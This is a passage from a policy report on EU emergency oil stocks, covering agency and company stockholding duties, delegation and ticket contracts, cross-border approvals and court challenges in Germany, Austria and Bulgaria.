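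In March 2026 major suppliers, including refiners and importers, still held Britain's oil stocks. These totalled 76.6 million barrels, according to the UK government's *UK joins IEA members in coordinated oil stock release*. They would last 51 days at the demand given in the same announcement, about 1.5 million barrels a day. The EU defines both stocks and consumption differently in its calculation, so this figure does not prove that Britain would now fall short of the directive.

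### Why Spain divides the days between an agency and companies

The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* distinguishes between industry, government and agency stocks, and says most countries combine them. In a mixed system, an agency and companies each hold part of the emergency stocks. Spain requires stocks equal to 92 days of sales or consumption, of which its agency, CORES, holds 42 days and companies hold 50. For liquefied petroleum gas, companies alone hold 20 days.

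Companies with a stockholding duty must also pay for CORES's share of the stocks. The 2026 fee is €0.0891 per cubic metre of diesel sold for each day CORES covers. For 42 days this comes to €3.74 per cubic metre, or 0.37 cents a litre. In December 2025, when the fee was slightly higher, CORES put it at 0.38 cents of the average diesel price of 142.5 cents a litre. The rest of the price includes the cost of the companies' own 50 days of stocks, which CORES does not show separately.

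CORES gives three reasons for having both an agency and a company obligation. An agency keeps part of the debt off the companies' books. It can borrow more cheaply than they can, which lowers the cost of the whole system. And the state has more flexibility when it releases stocks. CORES has an interest in this argument, but the government has used the flexibility. In April 2025 it had CORES offer oil to wholesalers at market prices, by sale or loan, under an order in BOE (2025), the official gazette. With a company obligation alone, the government would have had no publicly controlled oil to offer.

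The two parts also differ in content and location. CORES's stock is all in Spain, under a government-approved distribution plan, and about 70% of it is finished fuel, mostly diesel and similar oils. The companies' part includes a significant amount of crude oil and other raw materials, and a small percentage of it is abroad. Spanish refineries can use that crude, and CORES's diesel is available if the refineries have problems.

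Another advantage is that the government can change how many days of stock the agency and the companies each hold. CORES once covered 30 days and companies 60. From April to December 2021 a ministerial order raised the agency's share to 50 days and reduced the companies' to 42, without changing the total. A state that relies entirely on companies would first have to create an agency and wait for it to buy oil.

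However, mixed systems are harder to keep track of, especially when governments change the duties through separate orders with no fixed end date. After the release in spring 2025, the Spanish government reinstated the agency's duty from 31 May 2025 but the companies' duty only from 1 January 2026 (another order in BOE, 2025). CORES's *Industry reserves* gives the companies' present duty as 50 days, with a temporary cut of 4 days for the main fuels since March 2026. Yet CORES's presentation of July 2026 still mentions a temporary cut of 7.8 days that dates from 2022.

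Other states divide the duty between companies and a central body differently. In the Netherlands, both companies and the stock agency COVA hold oil. When DECC asked about the Dutch system for its 2015 review, companies could keep any amount of their stock abroad, while COVA aimed to meet most of its own obligation in the Dutch market. The table of contents of Denmark's act, Klima-, Energi- og Bygningsministeriet's *LOV nr 354 af 24/04/2012* (2012), lists one chapter on a central stockholding entity and others on the companies' duty and its delegation. Finland has both a 1994 act on compulsory stocks of imported fuels and a state emergency supply agency, according to the IEA's *Finland's legislation on oil security*.

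### The case for company obligations

Putting the duty on companies appeals to finance ministries because it keeps the expense off the public budget. One of Britain's stated aims was to regulate "without taxpayer liability", according to the UK government's *Emergency oil stocking*. A new terminal for 500,000 cubic metres costs about €50 million to build and another €200 million to fill with a mixture of crude and products, according to S&P Global's *EU oil stocks reform unlikely to revise 90-day storage target* (2026). Whoever owns the oil therefore has to finance four fifths of the investment.

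Companies that hold the stocks take on the debt instead, though, and it may cost more. CORES's fee is about €33 a year for each cubic metre of diesel in its reserve, or some €39 a tonne. The British study's £47 a tonne was worth roughly €55 at 2010 exchange rates. This only loosely supports the claim that an agency is cheaper, because the figures are 16 years apart and rest on different methods. CORES, like EBV, also bought its oil cheaply, at an average of $48 a barrel against a market value of $79 at the end of 2025.

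A better argument is that companies' oil is already in the supply chain, in refineries and depots that load tankers every day. In Britain, the minister releases stocks by lowering the obligation, and the companies can then sell the surplus through their usual channels without an auction, as the IEA's *United Kingdom's legislation on oil security* explains.

It is less certain that they sell more than they would have anyway. At the end of 2024 Spanish companies had to hold 42.1 days of stocks and held 58.1. They could already have sold 16 days' worth legally, so a cut of a few days would not have removed a constraint on the industry as a whole, though an individual company with little to spare might still have needed it. The surplus also suggests that companies would keep much of this oil for their own business even without a duty. If so, the duty adds less to a country's security than the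 number of days implies.

Fuel also deteriorates in storage, and companies replace it through normal trade. An agency with separate tanks has to arrange the replacement itself. CORES, for example, holds tenders to swap ageing fuel with oil companies. But it keeps most of its finished products in shared tanks, where the storage firms maintain the quality. The need to replace ageing fuel is therefore a reason to use shared tanks, whoever owns the oil.

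### The objections

Emergency oil is hard to tell from working stock when both are in the same tanks. Suppose a company must hold 8,000 tonnes and has 10,000 in its depot, but needs 3,000 to keep the depot running. It complies with the law, yet can release only 7,000 tonnes without disrupting its own deliveries. The directive's flat 10% deduction is too small for a company that needs this much. A national law could require companies to hold their operating minimum on top of the emergency stock. This would make the reserve more reliable, but companies would need more oil and more tanks.

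A company obligation is also harder on small importers, which lack a refiner's tanks and oil. Britain's lower rate for importers eased the burden but contributed to the national shortfall. Spain addresses the burden by letting its agency take over some or all of a company's duty under certain conditions. At the 2026 fee, an importer would pay €4.46 per cubic metre of diesel sold for the extra 50 days. Easing the burden on small importers is a strong practical reason for a mixed system.

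Companies can also close or fail. In Spain the six largest operators have more than 80% of the market, so losing one of them would remove a large part of the reserve that companies hold. Competitors can take over a departing company's customers and its duty, but the British experience shows that this works only if they owe the same number of days of stock. A uniform rate would make the transfer more complete, and a shorter reference period, such as a quarter, would make it faster but give companies less time to plan.

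Planning matters because storage tanks last for decades. In 2013, Hydrocarbon Engineering reported concerns that the British system led to too little investment in storage. Firms that operate in several countries also bear the cost of complying with different rules on products, reference periods and calculation methods, which Squire Patton Boggs calls a "complex compliance landscape".

### Which states use which system

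Systems that rely only on companies have become rare. There were six in 2008. By the 2017 evaluation, there were 23 stock agencies in 28 states, so at most five states, including Britain and Sweden, relied only on companies.

The table covers nine of the EU's 27 current member states. "Mixed" means that the law gives both an agency and companies a role, regardless of the size of each one's share.

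| Member state | System | Main features | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Mixed | Central stockholding entity and company duty | Klima-, Energi- og Bygningsministeriet, 2012 act |
| Finland | Mixed | Compulsory stocks of imported fuels; state emergency supply agency | IEA, citing laws of 1994 and 2008 |
| France | Agency for at least part | Agency already existed before the directive; specific stocks | DECC, 2015 |
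| Germany | Agency | EBV, with oil companies as compulsory members | EBV annual report, 2025 |
| Hungary | Agency | HUSA, an association of companies | HUSA stock figures, 2026 |
| Ireland | Agency | State-owned company with a levy per litre | NORA, figures for 2025 |
| Netherlands | Mixed | COVA and companies | DECC, 2015; COVA annual report for 2025 |
| Spain | Mixed | CORES 42 days, companies 50, before temporary cuts | CORES, July 2026 |
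| Sweden | Company | Importers and large sellers; no agency | IEA, January 2025 |

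## Letting companies delegate the duty or buy tickets

An importer with few tanks may find it cheaper to pay someone else to hold its emergency stocks. The directive gives companies a limited right to delegate the duty to a stock agency or another company. When they delegate to another company, they often buy a ticket, which reserves oil the seller already owns. Delegation makes a company obligation cheaper and easier on small firms, but the government then depends on a contract it did not sign, sometimes for oil in another country.

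### Who may take over the duty

Under Article 8, a state that imposes a stockholding duty on a company must let the company delegate at least part of that duty. The company can choose from four kinds of body to delegate to.

| Who takes over the duty | What has to happen first | Changing or extending the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The stock agency of the company's own state (the state that needs the stocks) | Article 8 requires no authorisation | No special rule |
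| Another state's agency that has declared itself willing | The company's own state and every state where the oil is stored authorise it | All the same states must authorise the change |
| A company with spare oil or storage elsewhere in the EU | The company's own state and every state where the oil is stored authorise it | All the same states must authorise the change |
| A company with spare oil or storage in the same country | The company notifies its own state, which may set limits or conditions | Counts as a new delegation |

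If a Luxembourg importer wants a refiner in Antwerp to hold diesel for it, Luxembourg and Belgium must both approve the arrangement in advance. The Netherlands must approve it too if the refiner keeps some of the diesel in Rotterdam. If the importer instead uses a company with spare diesel inside Luxembourg, the importer only has to notify its own government.

A company that takes over another company's duty may not pass it on again. Without this ban, a government might have to follow a chain of contracts through several countries to find its oil.

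A company can delegate its obligation only if someone accepts it, and the Council of the European Union did not generally oblige anyone to. It did set a minimum share that companies must be able to delegate, originally 10% of their obligation and 30% since the end of 2017. A state that restricts delegation below that minimum must have a stock agency and make it accept enough to make up the difference. For example, an importer that owes 10,000 tonnes must be able to delegate 3,000. If the state lets it delegate only 1,000 tonnes to other companies, the agency must be ready to take the other 2,000. Sweden has no agency, so it cannot restrict delegation below 30%.

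The directive also sets a timetable. A state must tell companies how it will calculate their obligation at least 200 days before the period begins, and they must decide at least 170 days before it begins whether to delegate to an agency. For a storage year that starts on 1 July 2027, the dates are:

- 1 December 2026: the agency has published its terms, seven months ahead
- 13 December 2026: the state has explained the calculation
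- 12 January 2027: companies have made their choice

Companies therefore have 30 days to decide, and must do so before anyone knows the exact quantity. If the obligation depends on sales in 2026, as it would in Sweden, the reference year has not ended when the state gives notice. The 200-day rule covers only the method of calculation, so Sweden does not necessarily breach it by setting the final percentage about nine weeks before the storage year. If a state gives notice late, its companies may delegate at any time. Article 8 sets no deadline for delegating to another company, so tickets are useful for covering a shortage that a company discovers late.

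An agency may charge no more than the full cost of its service. The directive's preamble links this cap to the right to choose an agency in another member state, because a company that can get the service elsewhere at cost is less exposed to discrimination at home. But the directive does not define full cost, which depends heavily on what the agency paid for its oil. At 3% interest, financing a tonne bought for €190 costs €5.70 a year, while financing a tonne bought for €700 costs €21. Two agencies that both charge at cost can therefore have very different fees. Private companies that take over the duty may charge whatever customers will pay.

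### Compulsory delegation and the French system

Article 8(3) lets a state override the company's choice and order it to delegate some or all of its duty to the state's own agency, but not to a private firm or a foreign agency.

The best argument for requiring companies to delegate to the agency is the agency's debt. An agency borrows for many years to buy oil, but ticket prices can change within months. If companies could move freely, they would buy tickets when spare oil was plentiful, leaving the agency with loans to service and fewer customers. They would return when oil was scarce, and the agency would then have too little of it. The 170-day deadline slows such movements but does not stop them. Compulsory delegation gives the agency reliable customers, but those companies can no longer look for a cheaper offer.

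In France, companies that put fuel on the market owe emergency stocks in proportion to their past sales. They transfer part of this duty to the CPSSP, a committee of the oil industry and the state, and pay it a fee. Companies have usually been able to choose between transferring 56% and 90%, so one that owes 10,000 tonnes would keep responsibility for 4,400 or 1,000 tonnes. Transferring 56% suits a refiner that has oil in its tanks anyway, while 90% suits an importer that does not.

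The CPSSP deals with the companies and their fees, but relies mainly on SAGESS to build up and hold the reserve. SAGESS, whose shareholders are oil firms, borrows money, buys the oil and looks after it in depots. It is France's central stockholding entity under the directive.

A speaker at a French Assemblée nationale hearing on SAGESS called it a form of collective insurance that has no effect on the state budget, because distributors bear the entire cost. The distributors presumably recover most of it from drivers, as in the other systems.

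German importers pay EBV a contribution and owe no stocks themselves. French companies still owe stocks, even though someone else holds most of the oil. A drafter who copies the French model therefore has to settle who is liable if the agency falls short. The directive keeps the state responsible to the EU but does not settle whether a company that has delegated its duty is still responsible to the state. If delegation is compulsory, penalising the company would be unfair because it did not choose the agency. A company that chose its own ticket seller should remain liable, because otherwise it has little reason to check that the seller has the oil.

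### What a ticket contains

The directive's preamble describes tickets as contractual rights to purchase certain volumes of stocks and calls them useful if they meet all the directive's requirements, but the articles do not regulate them by name. A company that uses a ticket to meet its duty is in effect delegating that duty to another company, so it needs the approvals in the table. A stock agency can also buy tickets, as Ireland's NORA does.

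The seller is typically a refiner or trader with more oil than it needs for its own business and stockholding duty. The contract states the type of fuel, the quantity and the depots. The seller need not set aside particular barrels and can keep using the tanks as long as enough fuel of the right type remains in them.

The buyer pays a fee, usually per tonne per month, whether or not it takes the oil. In return, it has the option to buy the oil in a crisis during the ticket's term, which is often a quarter or a year. The contract has to define "crisis". A release order by the buyer's government is a clearer trigger than a "shortage", which the two sides could dispute while the buyer waits.

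The contract also needs a price for the oil if the buyer uses the option. The parties can fix it in advance, but they more commonly tie it to a published market price at the time of delivery. A fixed price gives the seller a reason to break the contract if the market rises. For example, if a ticket for 10,000 tonnes of diesel fixes the price at €700 a tonne and the market rises to €1,200, the seller could earn an extra €5 million by selling to someone else. A price that follows the market removes that gain, although the seller may still want the diesel for its regular customers.

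Finally, the contract should say what the seller owes if it does not deliver. Returning the fee is far too little. Paying the buyer's extra cost of buying diesel elsewhere is better, but money cannot replace the fuel if none is for sale. The same problem would arise in a contract that reserved a compute owner's cooperation in an emergency.

### What a ticket costs compared with owning the oil

Ticket sellers and buyers rarely publish their fees, so this example uses invented figures. An importer needs 10,000 tonnes of diesel for a year. A ticket costs €2 per tonne per month. Diesel costs €700 a tonne, the importer borrows at 4%, and tank rental costs €2.50 per tonne per month.

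| Yearly cost | Ticket | Owning and storing |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket fee | €240,000 | – |
| Interest on €7 million | – | €280,000 |
| Tank rent | – | €300,000 |
| Total | €240,000 | €580,000 |
| Per tonne | €24 | €58 |

The ticket costs about 40% as much as owning the oil, and the importer does not have to borrow €7 million. Owning would be cheaper only if the ticket fee rose above €4.83 per tonne per month. The gap was even larger in DECC's figures for Britain, so a large one is plausible, though its size changes with the market.

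The two options also carry different price risks. A ticket that lets the importer buy oil at the market price gives it access to oil but doesn't protect it from a price rise. If diesel rises to €1,200 in a crisis, an importer that owns its stock has oil worth €12 million that cost €7 million, while a ticket buyer has to pay €12 million for the same oil. If diesel falls to €500, the owner loses €2 million and the ticket buyer loses nothing.

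This makes tickets attractive where the obligation is likely to shrink, as in Germany. An agency in that position could cover a temporary gap with tickets instead of buying oil it would soon have to sell.

Tickets look worse for the EU as a whole, because they usually add no oil. The seller already has the oil, and the fee buys a promise not to run the stock down before a crisis. If the seller would have kept the oil anyway, the buyer's country has met its legal duty without becoming more secure.

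Ticket fees also tend to rise when oil is scarce. When oil for immediate delivery costs more than oil for later delivery, holding stock loses money, so companies sell what they can spare. Fewer companies then offer tickets, and those that do charge more. At €6 per tonne per month, the ticket in the example would cost €720,000 a year, €140,000 more than owning the diesel. An importer that relied on tickets would have to pay this or buy in a tight market, when its customers were also short of diesel.

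### How a ticket can fail

A refiner could pledge the same oil to two buyers. With 50,000 tonnes to spare, it could sell one ticket for 30,000 tonnes to a Belgian importer and another for 30,000 to an Irish buyer. Each buyer, checking only its own ticket, would find enough oil in the tanks. The directive requires states to identify and account for emergency stocks, including those in tanks shared with commercial oil, so that they can verify them at any time. It also requires advance approval for stocks held abroad, which gives the refiner's government a chance to add up the tickets.

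The weakness is in the national registers that record delegated oil. Each state has to list the ordinary emergency stocks held for its own benefit, wherever they are. It has to list oil on its territory that is reserved for others only if that oil is part of specific stocks. The Belgian and Irish registers could therefore both look correct. EBV's inspections twice found less oil than companies had reported as reserved, which suggests that the problem is real but uncommon. An agency that relied heavily on tickets would have more to check.

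A government facing a shortage may want to keep fuel in the country, even fuel that another country has paid to reserve. The directive forbids member states to hinder the transfer of another member state's emergency stocks in a crisis. It also lets each state limit how much of its own emergency oil is held abroad. A right to oil held abroad may still be hard to enforce in time, because a court case can easily last longer than the shortage.

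Oil held far away may arrive too late even if every border stays open. The directive defines physical accessibility as arrangements that get oil to users quickly enough to relieve the supply problem. A formally valid ticket for diesel in a distant port may still fail this test if there are no ships or rail wagons to move it. National authorities should therefore ask for a transport plan, as well as proof that the oil exists, before they approve a delegation.

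**A ticket can expire during a crisis.** Luxembourg announced its contribution to the IEA's collective action on 12 March 2026. A ticket for the first quarter would have expired 19 days later. The directive requires full stocks at all times but sets no minimum term for tickets. It can also make a foreign ticket harder to extend, because every state that authorised the ticket has to authorise the extension. A national law could require tickets to continue automatically until a declared emergency ends. Sellers would charge more for this, but without it a buyer may lose its oil when it most needs it. Staggering the end dates would be a cheaper precaution, since only part of the stock would come up for renewal at once.

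States may not count oil that is under a seizure order or that belongs to a company, such as a ticket seller, that is bankrupt or has made an arrangement with its creditors. Under the preamble, oil also should not count if its owner faces a significant risk of enforcement against its assets. States must also prevent encumbrances that could hamper the availability of stocks, which could include a bank's claim on a trader's oil.

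These rules keep unreliable oil out of the statistics, but they do not ensure that the buyer receives the oil it has reserved. A ticket buyer does not own the oil, so if the seller becomes insolvent, the buyer may have to wait alongside other creditors, depending on national law. Oil under a ticket also cannot have the immunity from seizure that specific stocks have, because it belongs to a company. The buyer may therefore need to replace the whole quantity on the day its seller fails. Splitting a 10,000-tonne requirement equally among four sellers would limit the loss from one insolvency to 2,500 tonnes, but there would be more contracts to approve and inspect.

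Of the four risks, insolvency is where public ownership has the clearest advantage, because no ordinary ticket can protect the seller's property from its creditors. But better registers can reduce double pledging, and a longer contract can deal with expiry.

### XEOS and the approval of cross-border stocks

The 2017 evaluation of the directive found that states needed to manage cross-border stocks better. In June 2023 the European Commission launched XEOS, a web platform on which companies and stock agencies can ask to hold stocks in another EU country. The authorities of the countries involved use it to check and approve requests and to communicate with each other and the applicant. They can also use it to coordinate inspections.

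In the earlier example, the Belgian and Irish requests would both reach the authorities of the refiner's country through XEOS. The authorities could compare them with the refiner's stocks and notice that 60,000 tonnes of tickets depended on 50,000 tonnes of oil. XEOS thus makes double pledging easier to detect, provided that the authorities make the comparison. They could still miss a domestic ticket or a claim by the refiner's bank, because neither requires a cross-border request. States also keep any right to refuse that they already have.

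Some useful oil is also stored outside the EU. Ireland keeps emergency stocks in Northern Ireland, which may be closer to Irish drivers than stocks in Rotterdam would be. A chart in the European Commission's *EU preparedness 2025-2026* (2025) omits the stocks in Northern Ireland.

### The Netherlands and Luxembourg

The Netherlands has large refineries and storage terminals around Rotterdam, so its companies are well placed to sell tickets. According to *Our commitment*, by the Dutch stock agency COVA, the government added 500,000 tonnes of diesel to the agency's obligation in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. COVA now has to keep at least 4.1 million tonnes of crude oil equivalent. For 2025/26 this must include 761,000 tonnes of diesel and gas oil, 191,000 tonnes of gasoline and 13,000 tonnes of kerosene. Such minimums limit how an agency can use tickets, because a cheap ticket for crude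 would not cover a shortage of diesel.

COVA also stores oil abroad. COVA (2026) reports that in 2025 it began a large tender to fill a new underground store in northern Germany with gasoline and to sell part of its diesel. Deliveries were due to continue into 2026. Because COVA is buying this gasoline, a seller cannot pledge it to someone else or lose it to creditors. The Netherlands still has to get the gasoline across a border, but buying it avoids most of the other risks of a ticket.

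Luxembourg has no refinery, and its 2015 law requires every oil importer to hold emergency stocks, according to the country's Chambre de Commerce. Importers may keep part of these stocks in a defined region outside the country. In the first quarter of 2020, 99% of the regional stocks were in Belgium. This figure does not show who owned the oil, so it cannot be used to work out how much was held under tickets. Whoever owned it, a Belgian export ban or a blocked transport route could have cut Luxembourg off from almost all of its regional stocks.

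A regulation drafted by the Luxembourg government (2023) would spread the risk by requiring importers to divide their compulsory regional stocks between at least two countries, with at least ten days' worth in each. Importers could no longer count crude oil toward the regional minimum, which makes sense because Luxembourg cannot refine it. A further draft by the Luxembourg government (2023) raised the minimum number of countries to three from 1 October 2024.

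A bill published by the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's parliament, would also bring the stocks closer. It reduces how far regional stocks can be from the centre of the country, and lets importers count oil inside Luxembourg towards the regional duty. A smaller region shortens the journey but leaves fewer depots to choose from, which partly conflicts with the fact that importers now need depots in several countries. For a small state, this is probably still better than a cheap reserve held almost entirely in one neighbouring country.

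### Whether anyone has called on a ticket

In 2008, hardly anyone had experience calling on a ticket. The releases of 2022 and 2026 could have changed that, but there appears to be no published case from either year of a buyer calling on a ticket and receiving the oil.

Luxembourg's part in the 2026 release was too small for other governments to learn much from it about tickets in a severe shortage, even if delivery was perfect. According to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg joins IEA move to release emergency oil stocks* (2026), the country contributed 8,385 tonnes and had no supply problems at the time. It is unclear from the announcement whether any of this oil came from tickets. The contribution was about 62,000 barrels, or roughly 0.1% of the 63 million barrels that European countries had released by July.

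The Dutch experience is no clearer. S&P Global reported in late July that the Netherlands had only recently announced its first draws on stocks. It also reported that the European Commission had found "concrete operational failures" in the oil security framework, without linking them to tickets.

There may be few records of tickets being exercised because a release often does not require anyone to use the option to buy. Suppose an importer has a ticket for 10,000 tonnes of diesel, and its government lowers its obligation by 4,000. The importer can reduce the ticket, if the contract allows it, and the seller can then sell 4,000 tonnes to anyone. The statistics would record a release, but the diesel might never reach the importer's country. That is enough if the aim is to calm the world market, but it does not show that the importer could have obtained the diesel if its own customers had run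 out.

According to the European Commission's *Workshops on the revision of the EU Oil Stocks Directive* (2026), weaknesses exposed by the Middle East crisis led to a revision of the directive. The proposal of 2 December would replace the 2009 directive (Προκοπίου, 2026, in *Φυσικό αέριο*). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, enerji arz güvenliğini güçlendirmek için yeni kurallar önerdi* reported that the proposal would give the Commission a more active role in coordinating releases in a regional or EU-wide emergency. That could help when a buyer and seller are in different countries. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, and Article 8 of the 2009 directive applies in the meantime.

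A stock agency could test tickets before a severe shortage by calling on a small one, say for 500 tonnes of diesel from a foreign depot, and recording how long each approval, payment and delivery took. It would have to pay for the transport and for a contract that allowed such a test, but it could resell the diesel.

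## Making the duty withstand a court challenge

Delegation and tickets make emergency stocks cheaper to hold, but a company may still object that securing the country's oil supply is a public task which it should not have to carry out at its own expense. Oil users and importers have challenged stockholding duties in Germany, Austria and Bulgaria. The German Federal Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both accepted such duties in principle but set conditions that a drafter has to meet. Compute owners could bring similar challenges against a law that made them act for the public at their own expense.

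### The tests a court applies

A company can argue that the duty interferes with its property, restricts its freedom to do business, or treats it worse than comparable firms. With each argument, it can also claim that the burden is disproportionate. Courts test proportionality by asking, in order, whether the duty serves a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, and whether a milder measure would work as well. They then weigh the burden against the public benefit.

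The property argument against a stockholding duty is weaker than it looks. The company still owns its oil, although it cannot sell all of it freely. In German constitutional law, the right to property protects what a firm has already acquired, while freedom of occupation protects its activity in earning money. A rule on how much stock an importer must keep mainly affects that activity. In its decision of 16 March 1971 on oil stockpiling, the Federal Constitutional Court therefore assessed the duty mainly against freedom of occupation, including proportionality and equal treatment, before turning to property.

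The court also distinguished between choosing an occupation and practising it. A state needs stronger reasons to keep people out of a trade than to regulate how they work in it. A stockholding duty only regulates the trade, but a very heavy one could keep new importers out in practice.

EU law has similar tests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property (Article 17), and Article 52(1) requires any limits on them to be proportionate. The Charter binds member states when they implement EU law, which includes transposing the directive. The Council of the European Union declared in the preamble that the directive goes no further than necessary. That supports the EU's requirement that states keep stocks, but it does not show that a particular state has divided the burden fairly among its companies.

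### The German importers' case

An act of 9 September 1965 required German importers to hold 45 days' worth of their imports of the main oil products, and refiners 65 days' worth of their production. The refiners' figure was higher because, as in Britain, it included oil they needed for their own operations, so the act added roughly 45 days of stocks for both groups.

The Federal Constitutional Court decided four complaints against the act together. The government summarised the ruling two years later in a bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über Mindestvorräte an Erdölerzeugnissen* (1973). The court called a secure energy supply a community interest of the highest rank, because the whole economy depends on it whatever policy a government pursues. It also accepted that the state may pass this public task on to the oil industry, so the duty was constitutional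 in principle.

But the court held that the act was incompatible with the constitution to the extent that it gave the authorities no power to adjust the duty where a firm's structure made it a serious competitive handicap. The act required the same number of days of stocks from importers that belonged to refining groups and from independent importers, which neither controlled another company with a stockholding duty nor were controlled by one. Independent importers had less capital, found it harder to borrow, and had no parent company whose oil they could count towards the duty.

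The ruling therefore rested on the fact that the same rule affected direct competitors very differently, not on the size of the cost alone. The government's 1965 draft had contained a hardship clause that would have let the authorities reduce the duty in individual cases, but the act did not include one.

Austria's constitutional court reviewed the main provisions of the country's 1976 stockholding act under the rules on equality, property and freedom of trade, and had no objections to them (VfGH 1980). In a later case, it allowed an oil importer to challenge the statutory duty directly (VfGH 2000). That decision dealt only with whether the importer could sue, but it means drafters should expect companies to challenge the statute itself as well as the orders made under it.

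### From relief to an agency

The German court had suggested that parliament could close the gap either by adding a hardship clause for individual cases or by giving independent importers longer to build up their stocks. The government chose the second option because it feared that individual decisions would lead to years of lawsuits, during which nobody would know how much oil a company had to hold. It was also concerned that some firms might arrange their business to look too weak to hold stocks.

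The 1973 bill also raised the general duty, to follow the EU's move to 90 days, so the planned relief was considerable.

| Days of stock from | Refiners | Importers linked to other obligated firms | Independent importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1974 | 65 | 45 | 25 |
| 1 January 1975 | 90 | 70 | 25 |
| 1 January 1977 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| 1 January 1979 | 90 | 70 | 70 |

In 1976, an independent importer of 100,000 tonnes a year would have had to hold about 6,850 tonnes, while a competitor linked to a refinery would have had to hold 19,180. The government expected independent importers to earn more than their rivals in the meantime and put the difference towards storage. It estimated they would need about 100 million Deutschmarks for depots by 1977 and another 50 million by 1979. It was willing to guarantee loans if the firms borrowed jointly, and to let them use caverns that the state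 did not yet need.

The bill exempted the first 5,000 tonnes of each of three product groups, which freed many small firms from the duty without noticeably reducing the national stock. Such an exemption gives companies a reason to split up. If an importer of 15,000 tonnes of diesel had divided its business equally among three subsidiaries, the bill would have given them only one exemption between them, and they would still have owed stock on 10,000 tonnes. A fixed exemption is easier to administer than individual hardship decisions, but only if the law treats companies under common ownership as one.

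The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, doubted that a longer transition would be enough, because it thought independent importers could not absorb the burden without state help. The government seems to have reached a similar view. By 1978 the law set independent importers a target of only 40 days from 1980, instead of the 70 days planned in 1973. In its bill to create the agency EBV, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (1978), the government said it wanted to change the system mainly because it burdened competitors unequally, and that past attempts had shown how hard this was to fix within the old system.

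The 1971 ruling therefore influenced the move to an agency only indirectly. A law with a hardship rule would have satisfied the court, which had not asked for an agency. But the ruling had turned the importers' competitive disadvantage into a constitutional problem, and seven years of trying to solve that problem led the government to set up EBV.

The government also cited the ruling to defend the new design, both to show that the state may make the oil industry carry out this task and to reject a purely state-run reserve. It rejected a voluntary private scheme because firms with cheap storage might stay out, leaving the others with the higher costs.

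Compulsory membership and fees needed their own justification. The government argued that oil carries a particular supply risk, so those who sell it should pay to reduce that risk. It also argued that members would get first call on released oil and free up capital, and that these benefits would match their contributions. This was the government's case for its own bill, not a court's finding, but it gives drafters a reasonable test for an agency's fee. The companies that pay should be more closely connected to the risk than taxpayers in general, and each company's fee should reflect its share of that risk.

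### Stocking a fuel the company never uses

In the German case, importers had to stock the kinds of fuel they sold. Bulgaria's law goes further, because a company may have to stock a fuel it neither uses nor sells. The law applies to companies that import any of a long list of oil products, but the stocks must consist of crude oil or fuels from four groups: petrol; diesel and similar oils, including jet fuel; heavy fuel oil; and liquefied petroleum gas.

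Two companies, Trade Express-L and Devnia Tsiment, challenged such orders before the administrative court in Varna. That court referred questions in the first case to the EU's Court of Justice on 14 June 2022, according to the official notice, Administrativen sad Varna's *Sprawa C-395/22* (2022). The Court of Justice joined the two cases and ruled on 30 April 2024.

*„Trade Express-L” i in* (2024), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, allows a state to meet its stockholding obligation with only some of the oil products on the EU's list. The state may also impose a stockholding duty on a company because it has imported a listed product. It may require the company to stock a different product from the one it imported, even if the company has no use for the required product and the duty is a considerable financial burden, as long as the duty is proportionate.

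This gives governments a lot of freedom, but companies could still win on the final condition. In this procedure the EU court interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute, so the Bulgarian judges still had to apply the proportionality test to the facts.

A parallel case before the same Varna court gives an example of those facts. According to an order of the Административен съд – Варна (2022), the chemical company Solvay Sodi imported 295,844 tonnes of petroleum coke, a solid refinery product, in 2021 and burned it to generate heat and electricity. The state reserve agency told it to hold 53,422 tonnes of heavy fuel oil for a year from 1 July 2022. By weight, that equalled about 66 days of its coke imports. Solvay did not use heavy fuel oil and said the quantity was comparable to Bulgaria's entire consumption of it in 2021. It did not build the stock, and the agency fined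 it 26.7 million leva (€13.7 million).

The Bulgarian rule has a logic, because coke imports add to the country's net oil imports and so to the stock it must keep under the directive's import test. If coke importers were exempt, other companies would have to hold more. But if Solvay's comparison is right, it is harder to explain why the reserve should contain so much of a fuel the country hardly burns. A court could accept that Solvay must contribute and still doubt that this order was a suitable way to prepare for a shortage.

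### Who may be caught

A law can safely impose the duty on companies whose own business creates or increases the need for emergency stocks, even if they are not refiners. In 1973 the German government refused to limit the duty to companies that imported crude, because imports of finished products covered about a quarter of sales. Those imports were no safer than crude imports, since a crude oil crisis would also have hit the neighbouring countries they came from.

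Under the 2024 judgment, a state could impose the duty on a candle maker that imports 2,000 tonnes of paraffin wax a year, because wax is on the EU's list of oil products. At the same ratio as in the Solvay order, the company would have to hold about 360 tonnes of fuel oil, although it may not have a tank. Its connection to the risk is enough in law, but the extra security would hardly be worth the trouble. An exemption for the first 5,000 tonnes, like the German one, would free the candle maker from the duty but still leave Solvay subject to it.

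New companies need separate treatment, because a duty that applies in full on the first day could keep them out of the market. The 1973 bill would have given them two years to reach the full duty. A new importer would have held nothing for three months, then 8 days of stock, adding another 8 days each quarter until the full duty applied. The bill excluded anyone who had been in the business during the previous two years, directly or through an affiliate, so an established company could not have used this rule by reopening under another name.

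### When the burden becomes excessive

A high cost alone does not make the duty unlawful. In 1973 the German government expected the higher stocks to cost 1.60 Deutschmarks a tonne on average, or no more than 0.15 pfennigs a litre if companies passed on the full cost. But passing on the cost depends on competitors having similar costs, so the German case suggests comparing a company's burden with that of its direct rivals rather than with its profits.

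The purchase price of the stock is higher than the real burden, because the company still owns the oil and can sell it later. Assuming heavy fuel oil cost €500 a tonne, Solvay would have had to tie up €26.7 million. Assuming also 4% interest and storage at €2.50 per tonne per month, the yearly cost would have been about €2.7 million, or €9 for each tonne of coke it imported. The purchase price still matters when a company can't borrow the money, which was part of the independent importers' problem in Germany.

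It can also be difficult to decide which competitors to compare Solvay with. A chemical company that burns coal or gas has no oil stocks to finance, so Solvay could argue that the duty puts it at a disadvantage. The government could answer that Solvay chose an oil product and that every importer of that product has the same duty. The government's argument seems stronger, since any duty on oil makes oil less attractive than other fuels. Solvay would have a better case if another coke importer received relief that Solvay could not get.

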